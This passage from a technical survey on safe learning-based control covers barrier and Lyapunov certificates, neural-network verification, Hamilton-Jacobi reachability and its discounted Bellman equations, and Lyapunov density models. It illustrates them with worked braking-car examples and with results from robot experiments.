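For example, let W be the distance from the goal, with L_W = 1, L_Δ = 3 and τ = 0.01. At distance 1, the model predicts a next distance of 0.7 ± 0.2. The worst case is 0.9, which is below the required 0.97, so the state passes. At distance 2, there is less data and the model predicts 1.5 ± 0.6. The worst case is 2.1, so the state fails. If more data narrow the band to ±0.4, the worst case becomes 1.9 and the state passes.

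The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest level set on which every grid point passes. It then collects data at uncertain states and actions within that set, choosing only actions that keep the system inside the set under every model in the band. The data narrow the band, so more states pass and the level set grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these sets lie inside the true region of attraction. In a simulation, the algorithm improved a neural-network policy for balancing an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

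The method needs an initial policy that is already safe in a small region, and the designer must supply W, β and limits on how quickly the dynamics can vary. If the road surface changes abruptly at some point, those limits are wrong and the proof no longer holds. The size of the grid is another obstacle, because with 200 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 40,000 points and one with four needs 1.6 billion.

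More recent work still requires safety under every plausible model but doesn't use a Lyapunov function. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) permits a plan only if, under every model in the confidence set, the system stays within its constraints and returns to a known safe set at the end. The plan must also reach an informative state under at least one of these models. If the real system reaches that state, it collects the desired data there. If it doesn't, the deviation shows how the model was wrong.

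Prajapat and colleagues prove that this process learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, subject to noise, without resetting the system to its starting point. They tested it on car racing and drone navigation. The process can't find a safe way of operating if every route to it passes through policies that might be unsafe.

### Training a network and searching for counterexamples

A neural network can represent a barrier B for a system whose safe set has no simple formula. Yang and Sibai train one on sampled states, with penalties when B is too low in a state labelled safe, too high in a state labelled unsafe, or falls too fast along a safe transition. They generate the labels by comparing the trajectories of experts with those of a controller that ignores safety. Such training works in larger systems than exact methods do, but it gives up the guarantee of correctness, as Yang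 and Sibai acknowledge, because B can be wrong between the samples even if it has zero error on them.

Suppose an engineer fits the candidate B̂ = d − kv to drives at speeds of up to 2 and obtains k = 1.5. Braking changes B̂ by k + 1 − v, which is positive at speeds 1 and 2, so every recorded transition passes. At d = 8 and v = 5, however, B̂ is 0.5, so the candidate labels the state as safe, although it is unrecoverable because the car needs a distance of 10 to stop. Braking from there leads to d = 4 and v = 4, where B̂ is −2.

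Researchers search for such states deliberately, in a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner proposes a candidate, and a verifier looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to its training data and fits a new candidate. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists in the region of interest. In the example, the counterexample at speed 5 would require raising k to 4. The new candidate, d − 4v, is valid for all speeds up to 5, but it requires 20 units of distance at speed 5 when 10 are enough.

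One kind of verifier is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which treats the search for a violation as a logical problem over real numbers. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses the SMT solver dReal to check a Lyapunov function that combines a quadratic expression and a neural network. If dReal reports that no violation exists, the condition is proved, but a possible violation may only reflect the solver's numerical tolerance. SMT solvers also become slow as networks grow.

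Another approach, used by Vertovec and colleagues, divides the state space into small pieces and computes linear functions within each piece that lie above and below the network's output, its slope and the system's dynamics. Combining these functions gives a lower bound on the barrier condition. If this bound is zero or more throughout the piece, every state in it satisfies the condition. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, the candidate is invalid. If neither happens, the program splits the piece in two and tries again. Most splits occur where B or the barrier condition is close to zero.

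*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) splits the space fewer times because it also bounds how much the function curves. Each piece takes slightly longer to check, but the tighter bounds let each check rule out a much larger part of the space.

### How large a system researchers can verify

Ren and colleagues use ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so the boundary of the safe set consists of flat pieces. The set is invariant exactly when, on every piece, the system's velocity points inwards or along the surface. Their program finds one piece, moves to its neighbours, and continues until it has checked the whole boundary. The table gives the longest successful verification for each of their four test systems, with times presumably in seconds.

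| State variables | Units in the network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 + 64 | 216 |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 19,686 |
| 4 (linear dynamics) | 48 | 9,993 |
| 6 | 20 | 19,842 |

The six-variable system is the largest for which these recent papers report both a dimension and a verification time, whereas a standard model of a drone has 12 state variables and a walking robot has more. Verifying the six-variable system took about five and a half hours with only 20 units, about as long as verifying 192 units in three dimensions. A six-variable barrier with two layers of eight units took under six minutes, so verification time depends heavily on the shape of the network as well as on the dimension.

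Verification also showed that 7 of the 24 trained networks Ren and colleagues tested were invalid certificates because they violated a barrier condition. Training a larger network did not reliably help, since several of the 7 were among the largest networks for their system.

Vertovec and colleagues focused on network size. They verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds on an old desktop graphics card, while dReal timed out. On a smaller network, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. Their slowest case had only two layers of 64 units but required about 3 million pieces and 2,147 seconds. Their networks use smooth units instead of ReLU units, so these times are not directly comparable with those in the table.

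### From a verified model to a real system

A certificate that fits its samples may fail at a state that was not sampled, as the candidate with k = 1.5 does. A certificate verified over a region holds throughout it under the dynamics the verifier used, but may not hold under others. The candidate d − 4v passes for every speed up to 5 on a dry road. On the slippery road, where the brakes work only at every second step, a car with speed 5 needs 25 units to stop. At d = 20 the certificate still classifies the car as safe, but it hits the wall.

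The same problem arises when the dynamics are a neural network. Vertovec and colleagues' method can bound such a network just as it bounds the barrier, but the resulting proof is about the learned dynamics. Building stability into the model doesn't remove the gap either. *LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2026) trains a dynamics model and a Lyapunov function together and adapts both to a new system from a short recorded trajectory. It then corrects the model so that the Lyapunov function falls at every state. In the paper's tests, the model predicted more accurately than several alternatives. But the correction doesn't change the physical system, so the proof holds for that system only to the extent that the model's predictions are right.

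A designer can cover model error by requiring the certificate to satisfy its condition with a margin. Suppose the braking car can travel up to 0.5 units further per step than the model predicts, except when it has stopped. With k = 4.5, the model predicts that braking raises B̂ by at least 0.5 at every speed up to 5. The extra distance lowers B̂ by at most 0.5, so B̂ still doesn't fall and the certificate is valid for the real car. The required distance at speed 5 increases from 20 units to 22.5.

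Kaypak and colleagues prove a similar result for random dynamics. Let ε_μ be the largest error in the predicted average next state, ε_q the largest amount by which the model understates the spread, and L_h the barrier's Lipschitz constant. The real system satisfies the barrier condition if the model satisfies it with at least this much to spare:

L_h(ε_μ + ε_q)

With L_h = 1, an average error of 0.01 and a spread error of 0.005 require a margin of 0.015 at every step. Training encourages such a margin in the states the robot has visited, but the experiments do not bound either error.

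Those limits must hold in every state the certificate covers, including those near the safety boundary, where data are often scarce. Some researchers therefore fit the barrier around the training data, so the certified set leaves out states where the model's error is unknown.

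## Reachability: computing the worst future margin

Reachability analysis computes a suitable barrier function from the safety margin and the dynamics, whereas designers usually have to propose a formula or train a network and then search for states where it violates the barrier conditions. For each state, the computed function gives the smallest margin the system will have from then on if it takes the best available actions.

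### The safety value and its Bellman equation

Write m(s) for the safety margin of state s. One collision is enough to make a trajectory a failure, so we score a trajectory by the smallest margin along it. The safety value V(s) is the best score that any sequence of actions can achieve from s:

V(s) = max over action sequences of min over t ≥ 0 of m(s_t)

The system can avoid failure forever from any state s with V(s) ≥ 0. If V(s) is negative, s is either unrecoverable or already a failure, so the states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set.

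Comparing infinitely long trajectories is impossible in practice, but the definition has a one-step form. The smallest margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onward, whichever is lower. No action can change the margin now, so the system should move to the next state with the highest value. This gives the safety Bellman equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots with different bodies, writes in the same form:

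V(s) = min{ m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The action that achieves the maximum is the safest one available, so solving the equation also produces a fallback policy for a safety filter. Unlike most Bellman equations in reinforcement learning, which add up rewards, this one keeps the minimum margin, so a long safe stretch can't make up for a crash.

We can solve the equation by taking the margin as the first estimate of V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k updates, the estimate is the best achievable worst margin over the next k steps. For the braking car at d = 5 and v = 4, the estimates are 5, 2, 0 and −1, and further updates leave −1 unchanged. The estimate first becomes negative at the third update because the collision is three steps away.

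The car's exact safety value is d − v(v − 1)/2, because under full braking the smallest margin is the distance left when the car stops. This is the spare distance that served as a barrier function in the previous section. We needed to know the car's stopping distance to derive it there, but with the Bellman equation we need only the margin and the dynamics.

We can also compute a safety value for a specific policy by replacing the maximum over actions with the action the policy takes. Suppose a driver always holds the speed for one step before braking. At d = 8 and v = 4, the best actions leave a margin of 2, but this driver reaches d = 4 before braking and ends with a margin of −2. This driver therefore crashes from a recoverable state.

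If wind or other disturbances affect the system, engineers can assume the worst possible disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as a game in which the system chooses actions to raise the smallest margin and an opponent chooses disturbances to lower it. If gusts can push the braking car up to 0.5 units further in each step that it moves, its value at d = 8 and v = 4 falls from 2 to 0.5, because the car moves in three more steps before stopping. This value doesn't depend on how likely the gusts are.

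### Why grids stop at about five variables

The traditional method stores a value for every point on a grid of states and updates all the points in turn. For the braking car, with distances from 0 to 100 and speeds from 0 to 12, the grid has only 1,313 values. But with 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, a system with five variables needs 40 gigabytes of memory, and one with six needs 4 terabytes. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables. In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, so the method is usually called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Solving that equation on a grid has the same limit.

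For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to estimate V from transitions. They train it like a safety critic, but use the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation as the target. The network saves memory because it doesn't store a separate value for each state. However, it also introduces a problem that grid solvers avoid by initializing V to the margin.

### Why learning needs a discount

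The safety Bellman equation has many wrong solutions. Suppose a car is parked 5 units from the wall, so its true value is 5, but the current estimate is −10 in every state. The update returns min{5, −10} = −10, so it never corrects the mistake. If we cap the correct V at any number, the capped function also satisfies the equation. An estimate that starts at the margin never drops below the true value, and the updates lower it until the two are equal. A network's errors can push its estimate below the true value, and the update may then never raise it back.

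Learning is more reliable when the update is a contraction, which means it shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The safety update is not a contraction, because it leaves the distance between the correct V and its capped version unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made learning possible by adding a discount γ between 0 and 1:

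V(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min{ m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Taking a minimum or maximum can't increase the largest difference between two estimates, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so this update is a contraction. With γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate rises from −10 to −8.5 after one update and eventually reaches 5. As with a discounted cost, we can read γ as the probability that the run continues, with only the present margin counting if it ends.

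Fisac and colleagues compared values learned this way with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

### The discount makes danger look further away

The discount biases the value because the new equation mixes in the present margin, which is large when a collision is still many steps away. In every state below, the car has one unit less room than it needs to stop, so the true value is −1.

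| State (d, v) | True value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | −1 | −0.61 | −0.96 |
| (5, 4) | −1 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| (9, 5) | −1 | 0.86 | −0.80 |
| (35, 9) | −1 | 9.13 | 0.18 |

With γ = 0.9, the discounted value classifies the car as safe at speed 5, although a collision is inevitable. With γ = 0.99, this mistake does not occur until speed 9. The discounted value is never below the true one, so a filter that relies on it may intervene too late but never too early.

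Engineers can raise γ towards 1 during training to reduce the bias, but this makes the update a weaker contraction. At γ = 0.99, each update is guaranteed to remove at least 1% of the largest error but no more, so halving that error can take 69 updates.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues found that the bias reverses when the system also has to reach a target. A run that ends early then counts as a success only if the system is already at the target, whereas in a pure avoidance problem it counts as a success if nothing has gone wrong yet. They proved that their discounted method classifies a state as good only if the system can reach the target safely from it, and that the result approaches the exact set as γ approaches 1. The proof applies to the exact solution of the discounted equation. When a neural network learns the values, they treat the learned policy as untrusted and add a supervisor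 that uses a model to check it during operation.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that Fisac and colleagues inserted the discount into the update without deriving it from a goal for the whole trajectory. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, start from such a goal. They multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time, and only then take the minimum. In discrete time, this gives

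V(s) = min{ m(s), γ × max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

This update is also a contraction, and because γ is positive, it never turns a negative margin into a positive one. At d = 9 and v = 5 with γ = 0.9, the value is −0.66 instead of 0.86. In the paper's numerical tests, the boundary between positive and negative values matched the one in standard Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

The size of the value is less useful in this version. Over an unlimited horizon, the discounted margins along a safe trajectory shrink towards zero, so every safe state has the value 0. A car parked far from the wall then has the same value as one with exactly its stopping distance left, and a small learning error can make either value negative. A finite horizon keeps some of the difference between the two values.

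### Looking a random number of steps ahead

All of these methods use one-step targets, so information about a failure moves back only one step per update. If a network has learned that the car fails at (0, 2) but still predicts 2 at (2, 3), the one-step target at (5, 4) is 2. A complete recording of the drive shows immediately that the smallest margin is −1. Training on complete recordings avoids the delay, but the targets can vary greatly between runs, and the network can't learn from a run until it ends.

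Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, combine the two approaches to learn the safety value of a fixed policy. For each training example, their algorithm draws a random number of steps n, which equals k with probability (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). The average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 2 steps for λ = 0.5. The training target is the smallest of the recorded margins over those n steps and one further number b:

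y = min{ m(s_t), m(s_(t+1)), …, m(s_(t+n−1)), b }

With probability δ^n, b is the network's current estimate at step t + n. Otherwise, b is a number larger than any margin, so it has no effect on the minimum. Chen and colleagues reverse the signs, so positive numbers are violations and the target is a maximum.

For the car at d = 5 and v = 4, every target with n ≥ 4 includes the collision. These make up 97% of targets when λ = 0.99 and 12.5% when λ = 0.5.

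Randomly leaving out the network's estimate makes the update a contraction. The factor by which it shrinks errors is the average of δ^n, which is

(1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ)

With λ = δ = 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.50, so each exact update at least halves the largest error. As λ approaches 1, the fixed point approaches the true safety value and the factor falls towards 0. In the older method, moving γ closer to 1 improves accuracy but weakens the contraction. Here, designers can improve accuracy by raising λ towards 1, and any δ below 1 keeps the update stable.

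The proof by Chen and colleagues implies that the value is still too optimistic for any λ below 1. At d = 5 and v = 4 under full braking, the exact solution for λ = δ = 0.99 is −0.999, much closer to the true −1 than the −0.90 from the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, it is −0.41. Recordings have a limited length, so the algorithm has to cut off the distribution of n, which adds a bias that Chen and colleagues have not yet quantified.

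### Tests on a humanoid robot

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose simulated version has 37 joints. They first trained walking policies, then trained networks to predict each policy's worst future margin. The robot walked on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, or on flat ground with balls flying towards it. The networks took between 123 and 310 numbers as input, far too many for a grid. Each run began with a disturbance that pushed the robot towards failure.

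The possible warning time is the time from the start of a run to the failure, and the table gives the share of it that each method used. The last column gives results for the discounted one-step method of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

| Test | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 | Discounted one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 56.52% | 26.39% | 22.05% |
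| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% | 52.40% | 21.97% | 21.94% |
| Simulation, balls | 99.40% | 44.80% | 23.85% | 22.61% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 80.91% | 84.26% | 74.25% | 62.07% |
| Real robot, balls | 73.59% | 48.78% | 41.29% | 13.52% |

The paper also reports a "false positive rate", the share of states leading to failure that the network classified as safe. This measures missed dangers, whereas in most safety work the term would mean the rate of false alarms. In simulation on flat ground, the rate was 0.21% with λ = 0.99 and 49.31% for the one-step method.

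Neither measure penalises false alarms, so a monitor that warned in every state would use 100% of the warning time and miss nothing. The error in the predicted margin is a useful check because it penalises excessive pessimism. On flat ground, the mean squared error was 0.09 with λ = 0.99 and 1.04 for the one-step method, so the improvement there was real. With balls, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.18.

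In simulation, the results with λ = 0 are close to those of the one-step method, which indicates that the longer lookahead produced most of the gain. But the networks trained for only 2,000 steps, so the comparison favours methods that pass information back quickly. It doesn't establish how well the one-step method would do with much longer training.

The gap narrowed on the real robot, and its cause is less clear because lookahead can't account for all of it. For those tests, Chen and colleagues trained the λ networks with extra loss terms, including one for classifying states as safe or unsafe, but trained the one-step method without them. Even with λ = 0, which removes the lookahead, the λ network used 12 percentage points more of the warning time than the one-step method on flat ground and 28 points more with balls.

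The best lookahead also depended on the task. When people pushed the real robot on flat ground, λ = 0.5 gave the earliest warnings. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors made the distant future hard to predict, so networks that relied more on the near term transferred better from simulation. With balls, λ = 0.99 was much better than λ = 0.5, probably because a motion-capture system tracked each ball along a smooth path. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that the average lookahead matches the usual time to failure.

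Even the best settings missed many dangers on the real robot. With λ = 0.99, the network classified 20% of the states leading to failure as safe on flat ground, and 31% with balls. A warning also applies only to the current policy, so a different policy might still save the robot.

### Safety values inside a world model

Learning a safety value takes many samples, which the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes is a problem when a robot can make only a limited number of attempts. A world model can simulate these attempts instead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy build a latent safety filter this way in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

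The system first trains a world model on recorded images and actions. People or a simulator label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to give positive numbers to the latent states of safe images and negative numbers to those of failed ones. The classifier's output is the margin m(z). The system then learns a discounted safety value and a fallback policy from rollouts in the world model. In the driving experiment, each rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded observation and lasts only 25 steps, which limits how far the predictions can drift.

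During operation, the world model predicts the latent state z' that the proposed action would lead to. If V(z') is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 in their robot-arm experiments to allow for errors.

Nakamura and colleagues' first test was simple enough to compare with an exact grid solution. A simulated vehicle moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle, using images and its heading. The learned value classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a network that received the true state and dynamics. From 250 starting states in which the exact policy never fails, the fallback policy avoided the obstacle in 240, compared with 246 for the network with the true state. They also trained a world model on drives without right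 turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision, because it can choose only among actions whose effects the model has learned.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a simple collision check would have been too strict. The task policy had already learned from a penalty for toppling blocks. One alternative filter, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier but estimated the discounted probability of failure, with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.05.

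| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each method had 50 runs, so the last two rows differ by only one failure. They differ more clearly in task completion, since SQRL reached a similar failure rate only by preventing the robot from finishing most of its tasks. In one recorded run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

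For the third test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 random trajectories, 150 careful pick-ups and 150 spills. The researchers trained a poor task policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. A good task policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not noticeably interfere with it.

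The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. With one of them, it intervened before the spill, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar while the model of their motion was wrong. UNISafe, a later filter, is designed to avoid this kind of error by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the learned value can all affect the result.

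### Choosing the failure when the robot is already running

A latent safety filter normally needs a new classifier and a new safety value whenever the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define a failure with a single image, such as a picture of objects in a forbidden part of a table. A network compares the current latent state with the encoded image, and the margin falls as the two become more similar. During training, the system treats random images from its data as failures and learns one safety value that takes the chosen image as an extra input.

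In the simulated driving task, the adaptable filter's fallback policy avoided the chosen failure from 92.4% of recoverable starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. But the adaptable filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's rate. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the adaptable filter kept the objects outside the forbidden region in more than 98% of recorded states. The method has been shown to work only for failures that resemble images in the world model's training data.

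The user also has to decide how similar a state must be to the image to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold with conformal prediction, using pairs of images that people or a simulator have labelled as similar or different. With α = 0.1, the threshold correctly identifies at least 90% of new similar pairs on average, if they are exchangeable with the labelled ones. That guarantee applies to recognising a failure in the present state. The filter also applies this threshold to the learned safety value, where the guarantee holds only if the value's errors are small. Calibrating those errors requires examples with known future outcomes.

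## Lyapunov density models: staying near the training data

A safety value can track any margin, including how much training data the model had for a given state and action. Kang and colleagues built such a function, the Lyapunov density model. They treat the edge of the training data as a boundary the system must not cross, so that a planner never relies on predictions where the learned dynamics model had little training data.

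Suppose the recorded transitions come from a distribution with density P(s, a), and call a state-action pair in-distribution if P(s, a) is at least c. Kang and colleagues work with the negative natural logarithm of the density:

E(s, a) = −log P(s, a)

The more common a pair is, the lower its E. (E followed by square brackets still means an average.) A simple safeguard is to forbid any action for which E exceeds −log c. Like any one-step check, however, this can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares the problem to a drone that detects a tree too late to turn.

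### Two conditions and what they prove

A Lyapunov density model is a function G(s, a) that meets two conditions at every state-action pair. The next state is s' = f(s, a).

- Some next action a' gives G(s', a') ≤ G(s, a).
- G(s, a) ≥ E(s, a).

The first condition comes from control Lyapunov functions, and the second relates G to the training data. Together they guarantee that if the system takes an action with G(s, a) ≤ −log c, it can keep the density at c or above forever.

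The proof uses the same induction as for Lyapunov functions. By the first condition, the system can keep G at or below −log c at every later step. By the second condition, E never exceeds G, so P is at least c at each of these steps. The set of pairs with G ≤ −log c is therefore control-invariant and contains only in-distribution pairs.

Many functions meet both conditions without being of any use. If E has a highest value, a constant equal to that value qualifies, but it treats all actions alike. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the function whose level sets are as large as possible, because it restricts the system least:

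G(s_0, a_0) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t)

The maximum is the value of E at the least familiar moment on a trajectory, and the minimum is that value under the actions that make this moment as familiar as possible. No larger level set would work. If some sequence of actions from a pair keeps the density at c or above forever, the highest E on that trajectory is at most −log c. The pair's G is then also at most −log c, so the level set already includes the pair.

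This is the reachability calculation with a different margin. If the margin is log P(s, a) − log c, the safety value is −G(s, a) − log c, which is nonnegative exactly when G(s, a) ≤ −log c. Engineers can change c without recomputing G.

How much of the data passes this test depends on how people collected it. Kang and colleagues computed G on a grid for a system with two state variables that spirals away from the origin unless something steers it. In one dataset, the actions were random and centred on zero, so the data was densest near zero action. Because taking no action lets the system drift away, only a tiny region near the origin was invariant at a high density threshold. In another dataset, a noisy controller steered the system back towards the origin. Most of the densest region was then invariant, because the recorded actions already kept the system there.

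### The backup

The formula compares infinitely many trajectories, but it has the same one-step form as the safety value. Start with G = E and repeatedly apply

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), γ min over a' of G(s', a') }

With γ = 1, the estimate after k updates measures how unfamiliar the least familiar state-action pair within the next k steps will be if the system takes the best actions. Each update raises the estimate for pairs that look familiar now but whose best continuation is less familiar. The estimates never fall, and Kang and colleagues prove that they converge to G wherever G is finite.

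### A line with two equally familiar directions

Kang and colleagues constructed an example in which a density limit fails even though the planner knows both the dynamics and the data distribution exactly. The states are whole numbers on a line, an action a moves the system from s to s + a, and each action earns a reward equal to a. The system starts at 0 and plans H steps ahead. With H = 2, and with 100 different actions recorded at the right-hand end, the paper's formulas give these probabilities:

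| State | Recorded actions | Probability of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | stay | 1/6 |
| −1 | left | 1/6 |
| 0 | left, right | 1/6 |
| 1 | right | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, … , 99 | 1/600 |

Every other pair has probability zero. (The paper's commentary places the erratic behaviour at the left end, but its formulas place it at the right.)

A planner with a density limit of 1/6 looks two steps ahead from state 0. Going right twice uses only pairs with probability 1/6, so it satisfies the limit, and it earns 2. Going left twice also satisfies the limit but earns −2, so the planner moves right. When it plans again at state 1, the only recorded action leads to state 2, where no action has a probability above 1/600. Every other action at state 1 has probability zero, so the planner can no longer stay near the data.

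The problem shows up after two updates of the backup. E is log 6 (1.79) for the common pairs and log 600 (6.40) for the rare ones.

| Pair | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Right from 1 | 1.79 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Right from 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 6.40 |
| Left from 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

With a limit of 1.79 on G, the planner has to go left from the start. It moves to −2 and stays there, always at a probability of 1/6.

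A three-step density limit would also have worked here, but Kang and colleagues prove that for every planning horizon there is a longer line on which a density limit over that horizon fails. A limit on G works on all of these lines, even if the planner looks only one step ahead.

The result in this example also depends heavily on what counts as familiar. State 2 appears in the data as often as state −2, because its hundred actions have a combined probability of 1/6. Each state-action pair there is rare only because the data are spread over so many actions. A model that had learned the rule s + a from the other transitions would predict the transitions from state 2 perfectly. G correctly indicates that the data there are sparse, but in this case the sparsity would do no harm, and avoiding these pairs reduces the system's reward by 4 units over the first two steps.

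### Learning G from recorded transitions

With real data, engineers know neither P nor f. Kang and colleagues first train a flow model, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into the distribution of the data through a series of invertible steps. Each step stretches or squeezes space by a known factor, so the model can compute the density of any pair, and this density gives E for every recorded transition.

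They then train two more networks together, one for G and one for a policy π that tries to choose the action with the lowest G. For a transition from s and a to s', the training target for G is

y = max{ E(s, a), γG(s', π(s')) }

The policy replaces the exact minimum over actions, which would take too long to compute when the actions are continuous. The target doesn't use a dynamics model, because the recorded s' is already the state the action led to.

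The term most likely to be wrong is G(s', π(s')), because the policy may choose an action that never occurs in the data. The network's output for such an action is unreliable, and training favours actions whose G is underestimated. To limit this, Kang and colleagues train two copies of the G network and use the higher of the two values in the target. They also add a term to the loss that raises G for actions drawn at random and from the policy. The pessimistic term in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic serves the same purpose.

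In operation, G restricts a planner that uses a separately learned dynamics model. The planner samples actions, discards those with G above −log c, and carries out the remaining action that scores best on the task. If it discards all of them, it follows the policy π instead.

### What the guarantee becomes when G is learned

A learned G can be wrong, so Kang and colleagues bound its error, averaged over the data distribution. After K rounds of fitting, the bound is

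Rε/(1 − γ) + γ^K M

Here ε is the largest average error in fitting the network to its targets in any round, and M is the largest difference between E and the exact discounted G. The second term goes to zero as K grows, but the first remains because errors from each round carry over to the next.

Kang and colleagues define the recoverability factor, R, as the largest factor by which the density can rise along any trajectory. A system that can get from a pair with probability 1/600 to one with probability 1/6 has an R of at least 100. With R = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10, more than twice the difference of 4.61 between left and right in the example.

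The definition of R does not match the proof, which needs a limit on how far the density can fall. An error at a rare pair matters because it spreads back to the common pairs that lead there. Suppose the system in the example could never leave state 2. The density could then never rise, so R would be 1. Suppose also that in every round the fit makes G too low by 1 for a single pair at state 2 and is otherwise exact. The fitting error ε is only 1/600, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is about 0.017. But the policy would choose that pair, and the error would spread to both rightward moves, giving an average error of 0.29, well above the bound. With the ratio reversed, R would be 100 and the bound 1.7, which does hold. The proof also assumes that trajectories from different pairs don't merge. The formula is therefore better used to identify what makes G hard to learn than to supply a number for a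 safety case.

Even when the average error is small, the error at a rare pair can be large. If the average error is 0.001, the error at a pair with probability 0.01 can be as large as 0.1. The paper's final guarantee therefore divides the learning error by c, which makes the guarantee weakest at the thresholds that give a planner the most freedom.

Discounting weakens the guarantee further. The discounted G limits γ^t E, not E itself, so the limit on E after t steps is −log c divided by γ^t. Even if G is learned perfectly, the density is only guaranteed to stay above

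c^(1/γ^t)

With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this floor falls from 0.01 at the start to about 0.0005 after 50 steps and 0.000003 after 100. On a longer version of the line, discounting can remove the warning. With nine steps to each end, the common pairs have an E of 3.00 and the rare ones 7.60. If γ = 0.9, the rare end contributes only 0.387 × 7.60 = 2.94 at the starting point, so G is 3.00 in both directions and the planner can again go right.

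Replanning helps only if the planner can still find an action that meets the limit. With a discounted G, the best value at the next step can be as much as 1/γ times the current one, so such an action may not exist.

With γ = 1 the floor does not fall with time, but the error bound then also assumes that after some number of steps the system always ends up in states where E and G are nearly equal. This can hold for a stable system that settles regardless of the actions taken. The undiscounted backup also has wrong solutions, as does the undiscounted backup for the safety value. Starting from E avoids them, but the practical algorithm does not do this.

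A plain density limit gives a weaker guarantee. Kang and colleagues show that, if the dynamics and the density vary smoothly, the limit keeps the density above a lower bound for the H steps of the plan, but they cannot guarantee one after step H.

### Tests on a hopper, a lander and a simulated patient

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks.

| Task | State and action variables | Recorded transitions | Source of the data | γ |
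|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a one-legged hopper to a target position | 12 and 3 | 8.5 million | Trained experts with added noise | 1 |
| Land a spacecraft on a chosen pad | 8 and 2 | 1.65 million | Trained expert with added noise | 1 |
| Keep a patient's blood glucose near a target | 2 and 1 | 1 million | A standard feedback controller | 0.9 |

They compared the limit on G with a limit on E, no limit, and a limit on the disagreement between five separately trained dynamics models, which tend to disagree where they have little data. All of the planners looked just one step ahead, so only the limit could account for later steps. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

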